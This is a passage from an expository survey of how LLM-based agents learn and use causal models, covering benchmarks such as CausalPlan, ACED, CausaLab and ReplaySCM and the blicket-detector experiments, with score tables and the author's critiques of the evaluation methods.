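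In practice, the system also looks for repeated responses with a consistent direction and delay, and in one test on 140 records it found every true arrow and no false ones. But it counts any action the agent took as an intervention, even though whatever prompted the action may also have caused the change that followed. If a cancelled order prompts the agent to issue a refund and the warehouse to stop the delivery, the refund will seem to have stopped the delivery. A false arrow like this could lead the system to hold back a valid action until the agent had met a prerequisite that did not exist.

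### Models of consequences and models of behaviour

Fu, Ding and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents’ Actions*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested two additions to an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. The agent played the survival game Crafter. For the first addition, the language model writes a small causal graph of the current situation, such as an arrow from a skeleton to the player's health, and adds it to the agent's input. For the second, the system copies the game and tries three alternatives to the planned action: doing nothing, doing the opposite, and doing something random. It then scores the planned action by averaging

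$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r')}}$$

over the three alternatives, where r is the planned action's immediate reward and r′ is the alternative's. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the agent reconsiders.

| After 1 million steps | Crafter score (%) |
|---|---|
| Both additions | 20.4 |
| Causal graph only | 17.8 |
| Simulated alternatives only | 16.4 |
| Neither | 15.6 |

The full agent scored slightly higher than Chen et al.'s Causal-Aware Large Language Models (18.9%) but lower than Achievement Distillation (21.8%), which learns from the game's structure of achievements. Human experts score about 50%.

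The simulated alternatives come from an exact copy of the game, so they show the value of trying actions safely, not of a learned causal model. They also reveal only immediate rewards. Walking towards a distant tree earns nothing at first, and if none of the alternatives earns anything either, the score is 0.5 and the agent reconsiders a sensible plan.

In *CausalPlan*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of graph in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. They used recordings of earlier players to learn how the current state and the last action influence the *next action*. The system combines these influences with the language model's preferences. If the language model proposes no valid action, the system takes the action with the highest causal score.

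Average scores rose by 29% for Qwen-14B and 22% for Llama-70B. In the simplest kitchen, the graph raised Llama-8B's score from 121 to 141, and adding the fallback raised it to 151 (each soup is worth 20 points). The agent with Llama-70B still scored lower than two conventional reinforcement learning methods in that kitchen. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the task being too simple to need causal knowledge, but that explanation is doubtful because adding the graph improved scores there by 21% on average, the largest gain in any of the five kitchens.

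The arrows in the graph describe what the recorded players tended to do, not how the kitchen works. For example, a strong arrow runs from "pot with 2 onions" to "put onion in pot" because soups in the recordings needed three onions. If the recipe changed to two, the graph would still favor adding a third, whereas a model of how the kitchen works would need only one new rule. The main experiments also don't test what happens when the causal graph is replaced with an ordinary imitation model trained on the same recordings. The gains therefore show that recordings of competent players help weak language models, but not that the model learned from those recordings has to be causal.

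Mercier's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Surgical Interventions for Causal Exploration with LLM-Based Agents* (2025), used a learned model to predict the consequences of agents' actions as they explored simulated household scenes. The model came from BISCUIT, the method Gkountouras and colleagues used to separate variables in images. One agent, Predforge, saw the predicted result of an action before committing to it. Another, Causalforge, used the predictions to look for "surgical" interventions, which change one mechanism without changing the others.

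The model's errors were concentrated in the parts of the scene that mattered most, so Causalforge could not identify most of the surgical interventions and Predforge benefited only modestly. One likely reason for these errors is that the things an agent can change take up little of an image. If a microwave covers 2% of the picture, a model that never predicts its door opening can still be right about the other 98%. A low average error is therefore poor evidence that a model will help an agent choose actions.

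### Who uses the model?

Even a perfect model of the environment may not help an agent that has to decide when to consult it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models that read text and images an exact copy of their environment to try out actions in. The tasks included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and puzzles. Average success fell for six of the nine models. GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of cases, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all cases, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate every action made results even worse.

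Many agents got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without making progress. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to use the copy to confirm a single guess when they should have compared several. Fu and colleagues' agent also had an exact copy, but a fixed procedure chose when to simulate, tried three alternatives and scored the results. The language model only revised the action.

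*GAVEL* (2026) uses a graph that records what each action requires and what it changes. Ordinary software checks the whole plan against this graph before the agent carries it out. For example, if the plan takes something from a closed cupboard, the software can add a step to open the cupboard without asking the language model. On a set of simulated household activities, such repairs alone brought Qwen3-4B, a small model, to 67.7% success, and letting the software return harder problems to the language model raised this to 88.8%. Most of the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the instruction, which a better causal model would not fix.

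Another approach, *CausGround* (2026), shows the language model only the causal knowledge that its current goal requires. It finds this knowledge by working backwards from the goal. To put bread from a microwave onto a plate, for example, the agent must first pick up the bread, which requires opening the microwave. Across six models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma4 families, the method raised average success from 23.3% to 50.7%. The result fits Song and Cai's finding about highlighting the goal, and here the agent receives the causal knowledge and the goal together.

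### What has to change before the model pays off

A causal model improves an agent's decisions only if a simpler method would have chosen the wrong action, the model is right about the mechanisms involved in that choice, and the agent acts on the result. In many tests, the first condition is unlikely to hold because the environment's mechanisms stay the same throughout.

*Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2025) gives an example in which a causal model helps more after the environment changes, though it uses conventional reinforcement learning agents instead of language models. An agent pulls a lever to open a door, and a light comes on when the door is open. The agent is rewarded for opening the door, and the light has no effect on the reward. In a numerical version of this task, two non-causal learners scored 18.6 each and a causal learner scored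 19.1, so a test in the original environment alone would have shown almost no advantage for the causal learner. Fixing the light's variable at zero lowered the non-causal learners' scores to 17.6 and 17.0, while the causal learner's stayed at 19.1. Reversing the relationship between the door and the light lowered the non-causal learners' scores to 9.6 and 1.3.

The web service gives the same kind of result. These are the rates of slow responses for three agents that cannot see traffic and have no experience of their own:

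| | Log-trained agent | Manual agent | Modelling agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original load balancer | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| New load balancer | 30% | 42% | 30% |

The log-trained agent always leaves the extra servers off and the manual agent always keeps them on, so each matches the modelling agent exactly under one of the load balancers.

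## Can agents find causes by choosing their own experiments?

The log-trained agent could discover its mistake by switching the extra servers on and off. That experiment is easy to think of once somebody has mentioned the servers, but in practice an agent may face a slow service with dozens of settings and have to decide which to change, by how much, and when to stop.

Researchers test how well agents do this by hiding a causal model from them. A program draws the model at random, the agent experiments on it and gives an answer, and ordinary software compares the answer with the model. The evaluator knows the result of every possible experiment. The agent can't recall the answer, because nobody had written about that model before the program drew it. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, set their tasks in realistic places such as greenhouses and data centres but choose at random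 which controls have an effect. For one of their two sets of tasks, they checked whether the variable names helped an agent guess the answers. Without any data, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 45% of questions about causal structure correctly with realistic names and 44% with labels such as X₁.

Random worlds also make background knowledge useless. An engineer's habit of starting with the settings that usually cause trouble, for example, wouldn't help. The tests may therefore underrate an agent that experiments well in a field it knows.

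### One cause or several?

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the blicket detector, a machine that Gopnik and colleagues used with children, into a text game. Each game has four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. In some games either blicket starts the machine (the "any" rule), and in others the machine needs both (the "all" rule). The agent isn't told which rule applies. It moves one object at a time and sees whether the machine's light is on. After at most 32 steps, it has to say which objects are blickets.

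With four objects there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. If the agent tests a single object, 10 hypotheses predict that the light will come on and 22 predict that it won't. If it tests two together, the split is 16 to 16, so either result eliminates half the hypotheses. A good experimenter chooses the test x with the largest expected information gain:

$$G(x) = H(F) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, H(F \mid x, y).$$

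F is the unknown true hypothesis, y is a possible result of the test, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Testing two objects reduces 32 equally likely hypotheses (5 bits) to 16 (4 bits), a gain of 1 bit. Testing one object gains 0.9 bits on average.

GX-Chen and colleagues compared language models from 2024 and 2025 with a program that always took the most informative step. With eight objects there are 512 hypotheses, and the program eliminated all the wrong ones under both rules. GPT-4o eliminated 99.9% of them under the "any" rule but 92.4% under the "all" rule, leaving about 39 wrong hypotheses on average. GPT-4o-mini eliminated about 80% under either rule, fewer than an agent that moved objects at random.

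The "all" rule is not inherently harder than the "any" rule. Taking objects off a full machine one at a time reveals as much under the "all" rule as adding them to an empty machine does under the "any" rule. The program needed slightly fewer steps under the "all" rule, 12.7 on average against 14.6. The agents struggled with the "all" rule partly because they tested in a way that suits the "any" rule.

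The models also misread good evidence. When GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the program's records, which left only one possible answer, most still made mistakes under the "all" rule. In one run, GPT-4o wrongly stated that object 2 had started the machine alone, and concluded that its partner was not a blicket.

Adults have a similar bias. In one experiment, the machine's light stayed off for A alone and came on for A and C together, but nobody tried C alone, so either C was enough or the machine needed both. When earlier rounds had shown that the machine needed a combination, four-year-olds tended to call A a blicket, while adults and most of the language models did not. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the bias from text that adults wrote.

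The remedy has the agent write a varied list of hypotheses as short Python functions. Ordinary software deletes any function that contradicts the results so far, and the agent looks for an action that would disprove some of the rest. With enough hypotheses, agents did as well under the "all" rule as under the "any" rule. However, the prompt for writing hypotheses also stated that the machine needs either one blicket or all of them. The original agents had no such hint, so some of the improvement may have come from learning that the "all" rule was possible.

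*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) ran a four-object version with newer models and with adults who chose their own tests. Players succeeded only if they named both the right objects and the right rule.

| | Successes, "all" rule | Successes, "any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
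| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5 shows little sign of the bias and did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues note that even strong models generally did worse than the "top" adults, but they define top adults as those who made no mistakes. GPT-5 could still choose its tests better. When it succeeded under the "all" rule, it used 10.4 tests on average, but five would be enough if every test split the hypotheses evenly.

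Choosing the tests helped the human participants. Adults who did the testing identified the right objects in 69% of "all" games, compared with 45% for adults who only watched somebody else's tests.

### Which variable to change

The same calculation works for causal graphs. Take the chain A → B → C, the fork A ← B → C and the reversed chain A ← B ← C, with each effect copying its cause nine times in ten. The three graphs are Markov equivalent, so an agent that considers them equally likely has 1.58 bits of uncertainty and gains nothing by observing. Interventions differ in how much they are worth:

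| | Expected gain from one trial | Expected gain from unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 | 0.13 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Set B to 1 | 0.27 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Set C to 1 | 0.13 bits | 0.92 bits |

In a single trial, setting B gives about twice as much information as setting A or C, and with enough trials it identifies the correct structure. Suppose the agent sets B to 1 once and finds that A is 0 and C is 1. This result has a probability of 0.45 under the chain, 0.09 under the fork and 0.05 under the reversed chain, so the probability of the chain rises from 33% to 76%.

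An agent can't do this for every possible graph once there are more than a few variables, because seven variables allow more than a billion graphs. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) get round this by having language models propose a short list of mechanisms. Ordinary software fits each mechanism to the data, and the system then chooses an experiment for which the mechanisms' predictions differ most. Kabra and colleagues also built ActiveSciBench, a set of simulated problems in chemistry and genetics. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as its main language model, their system recovered 31.1% of 45 gene networks exactly and 35.1% of 57 laws for the speed of enzyme reactions. It needed between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the best competing method. However, the short list may omit the true mechanism, and an experiment that separates the candidates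 will then favour a wrong one.

### Recovering a whole graph

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) tested whether language models could recover graphs of four to seven variables. Each model saw 15 to 50 records of the system running normally. It could then set variables one at a time. The limit was the minimum number of interventions needed to determine every arrow, plus up to two extra.

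They compared the models with PC, a classical algorithm that uses independence tests to find which variables are linked and the direction of some of those links. A simple routine then settles the remaining directions by setting the variable with the most undecided links to a high value and drawing arrows from it to the neighbours whose averages change. Over 48 graphs, this combination had an edge F1 of 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22.9% for GPT-5.4 and 23.6% for random graphs.

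Random graphs score this well because the true graphs are dense. Four variables form six pairs. If five of the six pairs have an arrow, an arrow drawn at random has a 5/6 chance of joining a linked pair and then a 1/2 chance of pointing the right way, so it is right 42% of the time. If only two pairs have an arrow, it is right 17% of the time. In general, a random arrow is right with probability ρ/2, where ρ is the share of pairs that have an arrow. The random graphs in this test link half of all pairs on average, so they contain about a quarter of the true arrows however dense the true graph is. Combining the two figures gives

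$$F_1 \approx \frac{2 \cdot \frac{\rho}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4}}{\frac{\rho}{2} + \frac{1}{4}} = \frac{\rho}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

Deb and colleagues found the same formula by fitting it to their measurements, and they call the effect density leakage. The formula gives 31% when five of six pairs have an arrow and 20% when one in three does. The measured scores are slightly lower. On a sparser set of graphs, the random score fell from 23.6% to 16.9%.

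GPT-5.4's score is therefore no evidence that it can find the direction of causes, though it was better than chance at finding which variables were linked. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet also made different kinds of errors from PC. PC and its routine drew few arrows, but on average 67% of them were right. About 35% of the language models' arrows were right, compared with about 29% expected for random arrows.

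Experiments did not clearly help either. Sonnet scored 36.1% when it could not intervene, slightly more than when it could. Both models scored lower with access to statistical tests, because they spent more turns on testing, intervened less and committed to fewer causal arrows.

The comparison favours PC in that the language models had to read tables of raw numbers in a prompt and could not run code. An agent with a Python interpreter could have run PC. Sonnet still beat PC where data were scarcest, by 31.9% to 15.2% at the hardest level.

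### When the records are misleading

Deb and colleagues' records include every relevant variable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, tested 30 language models on incomplete records. In one set of scenarios, the agent designs a drone by dividing armour among seven parts, but it sees only the drones that return. Enemies can detect signals from a working antenna, so most of the returning drones have damaged antennas. The antenna therefore looks as if it needs armour, although a broken one helps the drone survive. The agent can fly 200 drones in up to ten batches before it submits a design, which the evaluators test on 1,000 drones.

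On the game's website, Chen and colleagues contrast two sessions. One agent suspected the archive, in which every drone had survived, and flew the standard design again. Only 40% came back. It then tried no antenna armour at all, and 926 of its final 1,000 drones survived. The other agent, in a variant of the same scenario, accepted that armour protected the antenna and never tested a low value. Of its drones, 344 survived. (The paper puts the best possible survival rate at 78–85%, so the first session may come from a different version of the game.)

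The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0% survival, while designs chosen at random averaged 52%. Giving agents unbiased records raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%. More reasoning made no consistent difference. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 66.8% at its normal reasoning setting and 65.4% at its highest.

Only 5–7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning in the agent's final report. This figure is less certain than the survival rates because the graders were language models and agreed only moderately on that part of the score. CausalDS, a related test from the same month, examined whether six frontier agents could separate correlation from intervention when analysing data, according to AI Accelerator Institute's *The causality test that humbled six AI agents*.

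### Repairing a broken system

ACED, from October 2026, covers newer models. It mentions two earlier tests of agents as experimenters. In BoxingGym, agents design experiments to discover hidden probabilistic models, and in Auto-Bench, they repeatedly query an oracle to uncover a causal structure. In ACED-REPAIR, the harder part of ACED, agents also have to fix something.

The output of a production system has dropped. The agent gets a report listing about 25 controls and 26 measurements, and it can run 15 experiments. In each one, it either records 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400. In one greenhouse, the hidden cause is infrequent irrigation, about 12 times a day when the best rate is 25.6. This starves the plants of nutrients and damages their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing the cause, and soil moisture correlates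 with yield only because both depend on the planting date. Correcting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

Chen and colleagues score the repair and the explanation separately. The score for a recommended action a is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$B(a) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{U(a) - U(\varnothing)}{U(a^*) - U(\varnothing)}\right).$$

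U is the expected value of the system's true objective, ∅ means doing nothing, and a* is the best action that a thorough search of the hidden model can find. A repair passes if B is at least 0.9, so the greenhouse would need a yield of about 1,005. To explain the fault, the agent must name a measurement that tracks the hidden cause, identify the measurements that only look relevant, and state whether each control that acts on the cause helps or harms. A world is accepted if both the repair and the explanation pass.

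GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model were below 4%. The ranking of the top two is uncertain because Sol's acceptance rate on the same 54 worlds was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs.

Each world has one of nine causal structures. The last three columns give the percentage of worlds that each model repaired, whether or not it explained the fault:

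| Structure | What makes it difficult | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A variable that shares a cause with the output looks like a cause | 53 | 61 | 61 |
| Selection | A filter decides which units appear in the records | 58 | 56 | 50 |
| Confounded reversal | The correlation points in the wrong direction | 38 | 56 | 39 |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 65 | 83 | 61 |
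| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reading but not the true objective | 72 | 78 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too much fails as well as too little | 37 | 72 | 61 |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly together | 3 | 61 | 50 |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms the other, and there is a second cause | 0 | 6 | 0 |

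Opus 5.5 attempted 60 worlds of each type. The GPT-6 models attempted six worlds three times each, so a 6% success rate for them means one success in 18 attempts.

The synergy pair resembles the "all" rule for blickets, since testing either control alone reveals little. Opus 5.5 almost never solved it, while the GPT-6 models usually did or came close to doing so half the time. All three nearly always failed when there were two independent causes, because they rarely recommended fixes for both, and fixing one recovers too little of the loss to pass. In three of the subtype worlds, Opus 5.5 identified exactly which subgroup to treat but didn't address the second cause.

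### Where investigations stop

Since the evaluators can grade any combination of settings, they can tell how far each investigation got. These are percentages of worlds in each model's first run:

| | Tested a relevant control on its own | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
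| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control. When they failed, they had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, by never isolating a relevant control or by moving it in the wrong direction. Most open-weight models isolated a relevant control in fewer than half of the worlds.

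Agents that ran a working repair then recommended it 95% of the time. Success therefore depended mostly on trying the right settings, which an agent can do by searching, without a correct causal model. Sol is a partial exception because it recommended working repairs in at least three worlds where it had never run one, so it must have predicted the result of a new combination or guessed correctly. Only 55% of the working repairs that agents ran came with a correct explanation.

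Forgetting was part of the problem for some models. In the standard test, an agent sees only its last result and its own notes at each turn, though it can run code on all the data it has collected. When Chen and colleagues showed agents the full history instead, Astra's acceptance rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, from 4% to 19%. Opus 5.5 repaired 52% of worlds, up from 39%, but explained hardly any more of them. Sol's acceptance did not change. Most deployed agents can see more of their history than the standard test allows, so Astra could probably do better in ordinary use than its 43% in the test.

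More experiments helped Opus 5.5 in a different way. With a budget of 30 instead of 15, its acceptance rose from 17% to 30%.

### A simple routine does nearly as well

Chen and colleagues also wrote a short program with no language model. The program records one batch of 400 units and ranks the settings by how strongly they correlate with the output. It tests the top three in both directions, then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. The program repaired 51% of the worlds, compared with 53% for Astra, the best agent. Choosing controls and doses at random repaired 13%.

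The routine succeeds because it tests its guesses. The worlds are built so that a repair chosen from correlations alone usually fails, so the result does not show that correlations reveal causes. The routine needs correlations only to shorten the list of controls, and a relevant control often correlates with the output even when the direction of the correlation is misleading. The routine is meant to repair the system, not to learn the whole graph, so it explains the fault badly. It also never solved a world with competing causes or a hidden subtype.

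The routine had two advantages over the agents. It kept all its data in memory, and its designers knew how the worlds worked. With the full history, Astra repaired 65% of the worlds in a single run, far more than the routine did. An agent that can write code could write this routine and use its own judgment only for the cases the routine can't handle.

A pass mark that simple methods can't reach would show more clearly what the language model contributes. *Autonomous Science Bench* (October 2026), another set of experiments for coding agents, has separate pass marks for discovery and learning. It sets both so that a reference solution passes and methods that don't adapt to their results fail.

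### When the question names the comparison

In ACED-QUERY, the other part of ACED, agents are told what to find out, so they don't have to work out what to ask. The question might be whether one variable affects another, which variables cause a given outcome, or which treatment helps without harming a protected group. The hidden worlds have 10 to 30 variables, each with a few possible values. The agent can collect data and run experiments, but it must answer within four turns.

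On the simplest questions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% in at least one version of the agent. On the main set, when the agent had separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation, Opus 5.5 scored 94%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%. A classical method that used its experiments to test the comparison in the question scored 96%.

The main set is easier than these scores suggest. Models that saw no data scored between 38% and 58% on a larger set of similar tasks. The right answer is "none" for seven of the ten questions that ask for a list of causes or effects, so an agent that tends to name none does well. Scores also depend heavily on the agent's design. Astra, the best model at repairs, scored 77% when a single prompt let it write code and 41% with the separate stages.

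Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the gap between the two kinds of task most clearly. It was among the best models at answering questions it was given, but it repaired almost nothing when it had to find the questions itself. In the web service example, "Do extra servers attract traffic?" is the kind of question Gemini answered well. If an operator asks "Why are responses slow?", the agent has to think of the load balancer on its own.

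## When an agent predicts correctly, has it found the right mechanism?

An agent with the wrong causal graph may predict correctly many times before someone makes a change that exposes the error. Similarly, only 55% of the working repairs in ACED came with a correct explanation.

Suppose a crystal's temperature is T = 10 + 2R, where R is its radiation, and its resonance frequency is F = 5 + 3T. A crystal with R = 4 then has T = 18 and F = 59. One wrong model of the crystal, the shortcut model, has an arrow straight from radiation to frequency, with the equation F = 35 + 6R, and no arrow from temperature to frequency. Another, the gap model, has the right equation for frequency but no arrow from radiation to temperature.

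| Predicted frequency | True model | Shortcut model | Gap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal left alone | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Radiation raised by 3 | 77 | 77 | 59 |
| Base temperature raised by 5 | 74 | 59 | 74 |

Each wrong model fails under only one of the two interventions, and the gap model can give the right answer even under that one. If a tester raises the radiation and lets the agent read the new temperature, 24, the agent will correctly calculate 5 + 3 × 24 = 77. It goes wrong only when it also has to predict the temperature.

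### Predicting a crystal's frequency

CausaLab's simulated laboratory, from May 2026, contains crystals of this kind. For each episode, Yang and colleagues draw a new SCM with three to seven variables, including the frequency. The agent receives records of earlier crystals and can experiment on one crystal, changing one property at a time. It must then set a reactor to the frequency of another crystal, whose other properties it can see. The crystals obey the same equations, but the base values of their properties differ. Only the constant in the frequency equation is the same for every crystal.

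These experiments shift a property but leave its causes in place, and the agent's instructions explain this. The results therefore don't show how well agents would interpret hard interventions, or whether they would notice the difference without being told.

At every step, the agent fills in a fixed form with its notes, its reasoning, all the data so far, its current hypothesis and the next experiment. The hypothesis must list the arrows, give an equation for the frequency and state the coefficients, in a format a program can read. For the crystal above, a correct entry contains the arrows from radiation to temperature and from temperature to frequency, the equation F = 5 + 3T, and the coefficients 5 and 3.

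Yang and colleagues score the prediction and the hypothesis separately. Their main score for structure is edge F1, which combines precision P, the share of the agent's arrows that are right, with recall R, the share of the true arrows that the agent found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

These are the results for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, with six variables:

| Evidence | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | Edge F1 |
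|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 records | 92% | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 records and 20 interventions | 80% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 20 interventions | 82% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The first row is the best-known result from CausaLab. GPT-5.2 predicted well from a graph that was incomplete rather than wrong. Every arrow it drew was right, and so were its coefficients for the frequency. It found about three of the nine arrows in an average graph, and the ones it missed all ran between properties other than the frequency, so it had something like the gap model.

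The task encourages this because the agent can see the other properties of the crystal in the reactor, so it needs only the frequency equation. With five properties and a constant, that equation has at most six unknown numbers, so six records are normally enough to find them by algebra. The other equations are harder to find because their base values change from crystal to crystal. Yang and colleagues' own figures show that one equation is enough, although they write that success requires recovering both a graph and its equations. The missing arrows would matter if the agent also had to predict how the reactor crystal's frequency would change when somebody raised its radiation.

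Another of their experiments supports this reading. With four variables, hidden disturbances to the other properties lowered the edge F1 of GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70. Its accuracy hardly changed on average, but it fell from 48% to between 26% and 40% when the disturbances could also affect the frequency.

In the last row of the table, 82% of the predictions were right, although the edge F1 was only 0.31, close to the roughly 0.27 that random graphs would score here by the formula Deb and colleagues found. With four variables and three or six interventions, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly in every episode but scored only about 0.34 for its written coefficients. It can't have calculated all those frequencies from equations that were mostly wrong. Precision and recall are also nearly equal, as we'd expect if the agent had written down an almost complete graph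 in about a third of the episodes and nothing usable in the rest. A low score for structure may therefore reflect poor record-keeping. Yang and colleagues describe intervention without records as weak for both prediction and structure, but for this model it was weak only for structure.

An agent can also identify the correct causal arrows but misjudge their coefficients. When Yang and colleagues added squared terms to the equations, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four variables fell from 48% to 24%, and its coefficient score from 0.59 to 0.25. Yet the share of its arrows that were correct rose slightly, from 83% to 90%.

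### Better data and a second look

Yang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5-mini the results of well-chosen interventions instead of letting it choose its own. With four variables, its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its edge F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.73. With six, accuracy rose from 24% to 44% and edge F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.57. They conclude that supplied records cannot replace the agent's own experiments for learning structure.

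I'd draw a weaker conclusion, because the drops in edge F1 are small for 50 episodes run once each. The experiment does show that much better data greatly improved the predictions but not the graph. The supplied interventions were meant to leave few possible graphs, so the data probably contained most of the evidence for the missing arrows, but GPT-5-mini used that evidence to work out the frequency.

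When GPT-5-mini chose its own experiments, it usually stopped early, leaving about half of its interventions unused in both failed and successful episodes. But successful episodes mostly ended with a hypothesis that fitted the agent's own data, while failed ones ended with a hypothesis that contradicted it. Yang and colleagues therefore required the agent to check its hypothesis against all its data before committing. Accuracy on four variables rose from 48% to 60%, a gain of six episodes in 50. Luck may account for some of that gain, but the check requires little extra work.

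A check like this can reject the shortcut model only if the agent has already changed the base temperature. If the agent has changed only the radiation, the shortcut model and the true model fit its data equally well.

### Running the rules on new interventions

CausaLab's hypothesis form has no place for a temperature equation, so nobody can run the hypothesis to see what it predicts when the radiation changes. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) requires a complete causal model that a program can run. Each variable is either 0 or 1, and a language model must write a Boolean rule for every variable that has causes. A program then runs the rules under held-out interventions.

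In Batzoglou's smallest example, R has no causes and the true rule is Y = not R. The data consist of one ordinary row, with R = 0 and Y = 1, and one row in which somebody set R to 1 and Y came out as 0. To replay a rule, the program takes R from the row, calculates Y, and compares it with the recorded Y. I added a third rule to show what the intervention contributes.

| | Recorded Y | Y = not R | Y = R | Y is always 1 |
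|---|---|---|---|---|
| R is 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule Y = R fails on both rows. The rule that Y is always 1 (which ReplaySCM does not allow) fits the ordinary row and fails only when an intervention sets R. If an intervention sets Y itself, the program uses the set value and does not score it, since the rule for Y did not produce it. Two rules that always give the same result, such as "not R" and "not (R and R)", get the same score.

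The real problems have six to ten variables, three of which have no causes. The language model reads at least eight tables, usually of 10 to 12 rows each, and each from a different hard intervention or from the undisturbed system. The program then replays the rules on eight more tables. In the version below, the language model is told which three variables have no causes but not the order in which the others affect one another.

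| 250 problems, order hidden | Parent F1 | All parents right | Fits every training table | Also fits every held-out table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 28% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.84 | 19% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 16% | 18% | 12% |
| Graph search, then rule search | – | – | 99.6% | 62% |
| Rule search alone | – | – | 90% | 54% |

Parent F1 is edge F1 for the arrows that the rules imply. GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 but found exactly the right parents for only 74% of the variables. If errors were independent, it would get every variable's parents right in only 0.74⁵, or 22%, of problems with five variables to explain.

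Half a page of rules can also fit dozens of rows and still be wrong. In one problem, X5 depends on four other variables, and GPT-5.4's rule for it disagrees with the true rule on three of the 16 possible combinations. None of those three combinations appeared in the training rows that tested X5, so the rule fitted all of those rows. A held-out intervention then produced one of the three, with all four inputs at 0. X5 was 1, but GPT-5.4's rule gave 0.

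The last two rows of the table are ordinary search programs, which try rules until they find a set that fits the data. Their comparison with the language models is uneven, because the language models answered without tools or feedback and ran mostly at a medium reasoning setting. The search programs are more useful as a guide to how difficult the problems are. They fitted nearly all the training data, yet more than a third of their answers failed on a new intervention. The training data were often consistent with several models, and a program that finds one of them cannot determine whether it is the true one.

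### Looking for rivals that fit the same data

In another ReplaySCM problem, two models fit all the training tables but predict different results for an intervention. In the first model, X6 and X7 are each 1 when exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1, so they always match unless somebody intervenes on one of them. In the second model, X6 copies X7. If somebody sets X7 to 1 while X1 and X2 are both 0, X6 stays at 0 in the first model and becomes 1 in the second.

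Batzoglou audited 100 of the problems for such rivals:

1. He added three or four tables to each problem, choosing interventions that produced combinations of inputs the language models had not yet seen.
2. He added more tables until no short combination was missing.
3. He collected every set of rules that still fitted the data but differed from the true rules. These came from the language models' answers and from repeated runs of the search programs.
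4. For each one, he added a table on which it failed, until no known rival was left.

These are GPT-5.4's results at each stage, with the order hidden:

| | Problems with a known rival | Fits every training table | Also fits every held-out table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | 72% | 62% | 31% |
| After step 1 | 34% | 43% | 33% |
| After the full audit | 0% | 43% | 43% |

With the original tables, half of the models that GPT-5.4 fitted to the data failed on a held-out intervention. After the audit added more tables, none did. Many of the original failures therefore came from too little evidence, which careful reasoning could not have made up for. The remaining difficulty was finding any rules that fit. The two search programs found the true rules in 95% and 100% of the audited problems. The comparison favors the search programs, because Batzoglou used their wrong answers to choose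 the extra tables, but it suggests that an agent able to write and run a search would do far better than 43%.

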